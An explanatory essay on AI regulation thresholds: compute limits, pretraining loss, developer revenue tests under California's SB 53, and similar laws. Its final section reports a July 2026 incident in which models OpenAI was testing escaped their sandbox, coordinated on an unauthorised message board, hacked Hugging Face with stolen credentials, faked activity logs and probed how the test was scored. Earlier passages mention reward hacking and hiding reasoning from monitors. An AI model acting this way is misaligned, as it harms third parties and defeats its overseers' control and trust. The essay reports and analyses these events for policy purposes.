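The 10^26 figure first had legal force in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above it to the federal government. The order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25, so the 10^26 threshold applied only to larger, later models.

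The 10^25 figure came from the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December of that year. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, but other rules also used its 10^26 threshold. It appeared that month in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the new administration soon abandoned, and then in California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

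The rules do not all count the same operations. California's law adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. The EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that other models write for use in training. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the EU AI Act than under California's law.

### What Anthropic disclosed

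The disclosure was part of an argument about how to slow AI development. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed voluntary limits based on a different measure. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included some of the company's internal data. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the year's Claude models had used under 10^26 operations. McCandlish posted the same figure on X, adding that many of the models had used far less and that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

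McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and the other training after the first stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that Anthropic had left out the later stages. But the figure covers the training of single models, and Kaplan stressed that a great deal of compute also goes into experiments and synthetic data. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research.

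Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't say which ones fell below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the large Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded 10^26 and that several Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, had not. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thought that estimate was up to four times too high. Such estimates are difficult partly because older chips do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so an outsider who has the right number of chips but guesses the wrong format will still be off by a factor of about two.

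The disclosure matters legally because California's statute applies separate tests to developers and models. A single model above the 10^26 threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. A Claude model below the threshold is still not a "frontier model", so its release does not trigger the transparency report the law requires for frontier models. Anthropic voluntarily covers such a model in its system cards and risk reports.

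There is no documented case of a developer training a model below a compute threshold to avoid it. Anthropic attributes its low compute totals to efficiency, which would make this a coverage gap rather than arbitrage. Since June it has asked for a threshold ten times lower, which fits that account because a firm avoiding the current threshold would have little reason to do so.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because developers keep their training totals secret and outsiders could not see a cluster of models just below the threshold. Deliberately staying below it would gain a leading developer very little, which is a better reason to doubt that the practice is common. California's law mostly requires documents that such developers already publish, and a deliberately weaker model could lose far more in sales than the paperwork costs. A rule that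 required expensive testing or could delay a release would give developers more reason to avoid the threshold.

### Why compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms are the main reason. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to a model that needs exactly 10^26 FLOP today.

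| Rate of progress | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers only more and more capable models, even if nobody tries to evade it. The rate may also have risen recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan expects the trend to continue until a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26.

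Effective compute, which Anthropic and OpenAI used in their early frameworks, was meant to correct for this. At a sixfold yearly gain, effective compute would quadruple in about nine months with no increase in operations. But the correction requires an estimate of the gain, and only the developer has the data to make a good one.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and ability. Its operations count towards the total, but they can add far more ability in some areas, such as mathematics and coding, than the same number of operations spent on predicting more text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through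 problems before answering. The timing alone doesn't show that these models caused the change.

With distillation, some of the compute behind a model's abilities is used in another model's training run. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a smaller one on its outputs. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with a tenth of the training compute. If the larger model belongs to another company, the developer of the smaller one may never have come near the threshold.

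The last reason is the compute a model uses once it is running. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. This makes the system more capable without adding to the model's training total.

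### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommended legal duties for developers that build models using more than 10^25 FLOP and meet a revenue or research spending test. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

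In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's chief executive later called for federal legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Sacks responded on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, as reported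 in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that small companies would struggle with the cost of compliance, which large ones could absorb.

Sacks is right that 10^25 is within reach of a start-up. At the H100 speed given above, it takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. But a start-up that can spend $14 million on a training run is still far smaller than Anthropic's other test requires. The journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, estimated that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would currently meet both tests. As long as the bill keeps both, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. It would be much closer to the truth if Congress dropped the size test, which is easy to do when amending a bill.

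The December disclosure, four days after Sacks gave his figure, weakens the argument that 10^25 is far below the frontier. If some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26, their compute was less than ten times 10^25, and perhaps only two or three times 10^25 for the most efficient models. Other developers may well have models at 10^27. McCandlish said Anthropic cannot see their data, and he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do.

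That belief also bears on the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its rivals. McCandlish said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it would cover more of Anthropic's models. His remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, along with his claim that a 10^26 test alone had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. His argument about the compute test is fair, but it does not address Sacks's point about costs, since Anthropic can afford the compliance staff however many of its models the law covers.

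The disclosure also raises a problem for Anthropic's proposal. If algorithms matter more than the number of operations, a start-up's model trained with ordinary methods at 2 × 10^25 operations could be far less capable than a Claude model trained with the same number, yet a compute threshold treats the two alike. On the estimates of algorithmic progress above, a 10^25 threshold would be no stricter in 15 to 27 months than 10^26 is today. Lowering the threshold is a reasonable fix for a year or two, but Anthropic concedes in its own sentence about capability thresholds that the fix won't last.

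### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

Better algorithms let developers train strong models with less compute than a fixed threshold, and more ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast how many would exceed these levels by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
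|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. With either fixed threshold, each year adds more models than the year before.

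The paper notes that the law could cover fewer models than forecast, because some will be available only in countries such as China, beyond the reach of European and American rules, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. The number could also be higher, because the paper's database leaves out obscure models and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. The forecasts count models, not developers, so 165 models could come from twenty companies or from eighty. That difference matters more to Sacks's argument than the total number of models.

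Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 forecast is somewhat high. The method assumes that the largest runs keep growing with the total supply of compute, but Anthropic stayed at the frontier with mostly smaller runs and used much of its compute for other purposes.

A relative threshold, like the one in the last row of the table, keeps the number of covered models steady, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. It has the same fault as the Seoul definition of frontier AI, because a model can lose coverage when someone else trains a bigger one. If the largest run is now at 10^27, as Sacks's figure suggests, a threshold one-tenth as high would be 10^26. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

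### Limits based on loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures what the compute produces rather than the amount of compute. Pretraining loss is the loss after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about each token as someone guessing between two equally likely options, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms.

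Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November had 0.732. Cotra and Denain measured a recent decline of about 0.156 a year. If that rate continued, successors to the internal model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after it and 0.68 after about four.

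The proposal is for voluntary "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Loss is useful for this purpose because it doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before starting reinforcement learning. It also improves when algorithms improve, so a more efficient training method would not take a model out of coverage.

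Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

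Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The clearest is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
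|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it winds down the first stage of training or by letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Customers pay for the finished model, which might be just as good after reinforcement learning. But a developer that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie. Manipulating the loss would resemble what the French firms did when they passed 50 employees but declared fewer, except that the loss itself would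 change and the measurement would be accurate.

The third drawback is a perverse incentive. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss to push developers towards smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, and says some might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply. Kaplan thinks such models would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers intended.

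There is little evidence for that last step. In automated audits of four Claude models that Anthropic trained at around the same time, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. The sample is small and from one company, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. Kaplan concedes a risk that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. He answers that the monitoring models will improve too.

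The prediction about developers' behaviour is more convincing than the claim about safety. Developers already choose between spending on pretraining and spending on reinforcement learning, and a limit on one would make the other more attractive. Nobody has yet observed this effect, because no such limit exists. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a remedy, and one possibility is to count compute as well. A total that includes reinforcement learning would rise if a developer made up for a weak base model with a huge second stage, but it would not reflect gains from more efficient training. Loss reflects those gains but not the second stage. Using both measures would leave fewer loopholes than using either alone, although a small model with clever reinforcement learning that uses little compute could still trigger neither.

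Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Most of these results are available only after training, when the developer already has the model and may want to use it. Kaplan therefore also supports giving outside evaluators employee-like access and having companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research.

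## Developer size: the revenue test in California and other state laws

Compute thresholds and loss limits classify models. California, New York and Illinois also classify developers, and impose the heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Companies used to do this voluntarily, and these laws make it enforceable.

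California was the first of these states to pass a law on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the working group that wrote the California report on thresholds, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

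### Two tiers of developer

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Even a very large model trained only on DNA sequences would therefore probably not count as a frontier model.

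A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

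| Duty in California | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its framework |
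| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, by default every three months |
| Civil penalty for violations | None | Up to $1 million each |

Smaller frontier developers have duties (middle column), but these are weaker because the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers (last row). Safety staff at a smaller developer can still sue if it punishes them for raising concerns.

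The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and its internal governance. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose one developer's framework promises to stop training if a model passes a certain biology test, and another's promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass and both companies keep training, only the first company has broken the law, so the penalty gives developers a reason to promise less.

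One of the ten topics is how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new report. A dispute like the one over calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" could therefore recur under the statute, but the company would have to publish its test for revisions in advance and could be fined for ignoring it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and removed the clause on distillation.

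Legislators had preferred to measure a developer's size by its spending because most AI developers do not yet have much revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). That is still a good reason. The amendments made compliance easier for companies subject to both states' laws, but they also relieved developers with rich investors and few customers of the heaviest duties.

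New York kept some features of its own. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The regulator will publish a list of developers that have filed. The list, which has no equivalent in California, would show which companies accept that New York's law covers them. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

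Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same two tiers and $500 million revenue threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. It also required a yearly audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main step beyond the other two states. New York's original act also required an audit, but the March amendments removed it. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

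Lawyers differ on the laws' geographic reach. Crowell & Moring reads all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include foreign companies. Cooley notes that California's statute has no express territorial limit, but that the state's courts generally presume state laws do not apply outside California.

### Three developers near the line

Three invented companies illustrate which developers these tests cover. Alder is a software company with $8 billion in revenue that spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its best model leads the industry but, because Alder trains efficiently, took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Birch is a start-up with $40 million in revenue and billions from investors. It spent $1.2 billion on research last year and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Cedar is the AI subsidiary of a car maker. It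 sells almost nothing, but the group has revenue of $60 billion. Cedar does all of the group's AI work and spends $400 million a year on research. Its model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and is mediocre.

The table applies three tests to them. The last is spending of more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, a sample trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The computing costs assume $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip.

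| Developer | Cost of computing for its model | California: must it have a framework? | New York as first signed: a large developer? | More than $1 billion on AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $83 million | No | No | Yes |
| Birch | $278 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | $208 million | Yes | Yes | No |

California's law imposes its full duties only on Cedar, probably the least dangerous of the three. Alder has no duties because it has never trained a frontier model as the law defines it. If it had trained a single model above 10^26 operations two years ago, it would be a large frontier developer, since the definition includes anyone who "has trained" such a model. But its framework would only have to cover that old model, not the newer, better one. If Kaplan is right that developers will be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, Alder's position could become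 common.

Birch has the lighter duties, including the short report. It would become a large developer in the January after its first year with more than $500 million in revenue, so a company that started selling a very popular model in February could operate for eleven months before the duty for large developers applied to it.

Cedar's case shows how the affiliate rule helps prevent companies from avoiding the revenue test by putting a model in a subsidiary with no sales. Minority stakes are harder to classify. If the car maker held 30% of Cedar, whether it was an affiliate would depend on how much control came with the stake, and the statute does not define control. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* warns that affiliates could include major investors. On that reading, a single powerful investor could immediately make Birch a large developer.

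California's law is less clear when a parent company and its subsidiary split a training run. In the invented example of Larch, the parent trains the model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and the subsidiary adds 0.3 × 10^26. California counts the original run and the later changes together, so Larch is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold, and the affiliate clause combines revenue, not computing power. The subsidiary could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it used only 0.3 × 10^26 operations.

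A court might well reject that argument if two parts of the same corporate group made it. The same wording helps a start-up that lightly modifies somebody else's huge model, because the start-up has used hardly any computing power of its own. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the laws cover them.

### Covering companies rather than models

The case for regulating companies instead of models comes mainly from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since worked in the White House's science office and at OpenAI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that the model is a poor unit for regulation because it keeps changing. Developers update their models' parameters almost weekly, and some researchers are working on models that would learn continuously after release. Companies are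 much more stable, and rules for them could also cover all their models, including those used only internally, as well as their research practices and security.

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, developed this into a proposal three months later. Some of their best examples don't depend on any model being dangerous. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

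In another example, a company lets two models work together. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks information about dangerous biology, and the other is a weak model trained on unpublished data about biological threats. Each may look acceptable when assessed separately, but the combination creates a risk that would not show up in either assessment. The weaker model might also fall below every threshold.

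They compare AI with banking, where American rules often depend on the size of the institution. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. The comparison fits closed models well, because the developer keeps running them and can change their safeguards at any time. It fits open-weight models less well, because the developer's procedures matter much less once people have downloaded the model.

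Covering companies rather than models would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest disclosure at regular intervals, plus an extra disclosure whenever the company makes a major decision likely to raise capabilities or risks substantially. Anthropic's periodic risk reports already resemble the regular disclosures. The extra disclosures would shorten the delay of almost seven months that can apply to a modest new Claude model, but only if Anthropic considered its release a major decision. Both approaches therefore require some judgement about the size of a change.

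They also reject the alternative of regulating whichever models prove dangerous, because it would give companies a reason not to look for danger. That incentive could do real damage, since the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. This objection applies less to a framework whose members must run the tests anyway.

SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. Its duties concern the company's governance and security as well as its models, but they apply only if the company has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. The protection for safety staff is broader than the rest of the statute, because it covers warnings about catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their training compute. An employee who reported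 such a risk from Alder's efficient new model would be protected if Alder had ever trained a model above the threshold.

### Size as a stand-in for danger

A company's revenue has no direct connection with how dangerous its models are. The argument for the revenue test is that it exempts companies that can't easily afford to comply. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Many start-ups fit that description, but Birch is small and at the frontier. It could also afford to comply, since a bill of $10 million would be less than 1% of its research budget.

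A spending test fits that purpose better, because any company that can train a frontier model must have the money to do so, whatever its source. Anthropic asked for such a test in its June 2026 proposal, which would cover a developer above 10^25 operations if it had either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Of the tests considered here, this one sorts the three invented companies most sensibly, covering Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

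Spending is easier to disguise than revenue, because a company can spread research costs among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience of identifying entities under common control, for instance with the tests in banking law, and that the handful of companies at the frontier could hardly split their spending unnoticed. This is convincing for well-known companies, but less so for a new group of firms with interlocking investors, because outsiders might not know that the group was a frontier developer.

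The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from developers that no sensible size test would catch. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, the relevant developers might include small firms, universities and hobbyists. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They expect rules for large developers to remain necessary, and suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

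By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to change its definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how complicated the tests are, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Revenue does well on all three criteria, particularly for companies that publish accounts, while training compute is hard for outsiders to verify. The criteria could therefore favour keeping the revenue test, even though revenue is a worse guide to danger than training compute.

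The department can only recommend changes, so making one requires a new law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the thresholds itself. It wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

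### One policy for the company, another for the statute

Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary frameworks before SB 53, and each has since written a second document to satisfy the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, saying that its view of best practice might exceed or differ from legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

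| Document | Models covered | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Every model offered to the public, in periodic reports | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (statutory) | "Frontier models" | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
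| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Any model whose deployment might plausibly reach a danger threshold | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (statutory) | Models that meet California's definition or pose "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

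The documents that developers write to comply with these laws list more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones, which is surprising if the voluntary ones are supposed to go further. Anthropic lists cyberattacks among the risks its compliance framework assesses, but not among those for which its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds. Some of the additional risks are covered in less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and does not give detailed levels of danger for it, though it does for cyberattacks and weapons. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the European rules that the same document is also meant to meet.

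The voluntary policies cover more models than the statutory document does. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can cover a small model with a dangerous ability. The statutory document covers some models below California's threshold because the EU's is lower, but it would normally exclude a model below both. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. That coverage is narrower than the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level.

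A company has an obvious legal motive for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its statutory framework, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives it as a reason. If Anthropic had named the Responsible Scaling Policy as its statutory framework, it could have been fined for breaking any of the policy's ambitious promises. With two documents, a company can put what it is sure of achieving in the statutory one and what it hopes to achieve in the other. That may be better than the likely alternative, a single cautious document, but it means California can most easily enforce the promises that companies were already most likely to keep.

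It also affects which commitments a company can withdraw. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic dropped the general promise on safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It voluntarily explained the change in public. A company can rewrite a purely voluntary policy at any time and for any reason, subject only to its own procedures.

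A company can also change its statutory framework, even to raise a danger threshold or weaken a safeguard, as long as the new version still addresses all ten topics and the company publishes it with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company must follow whichever version is in force, but SB 53 gives the state no power to reject a weaker one. OpenAI says that material updates to its framework also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

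SB 53 also applies to the voluntary policies in some ways. It forbids any frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised a voluntary safeguard while secretly ignoring it could break that rule. The law also defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. California's attorney general could therefore argue that a large developer must follow both its voluntary policy and the framework it publishes under SB 53, though the companies could fairly reply that the statute requires only one framework.

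## Internal use: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The framework OpenAI wrote for California applies mainly to models the company has released. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### The break-in

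OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", while Bloomberg reported that there were three. Nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

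In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation based on access that OpenAI had granted. Many copies of the models had been working as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without supervision. About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

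The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours and used stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. When the two companies disclosed the attack, it was still unclear whether customers' data had been taken. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models also hacked other companies and compromised the data of a customer of another company. There were no reports of deaths or injuries.

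Much is missing from the public record. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of incident.

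| Critical safety incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
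| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He could have meant the threshold for harm or the one for training compute, and accounts differ. KQED attributed the outcome to the lack of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, while McCandlish, of Anthropic, attributed it to the 10^26 compute threshold alone. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report, which fits either reading.

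The harm explanation holds whatever the models' size. If OpenAI had trained them with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, the break-in would still have failed the first three tests in the table. If it had used fewer than 10^26, SB 53 would only have encouraged a report. OpenAI keeps its training totals secret, so McCandlish may be right that the models fell below the threshold. But a lower threshold alone would not have made the break-in reportable unless the state had treated it as a case of deception. The Office's later statement that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable" also concerns the kind of incident, not the size of the model.

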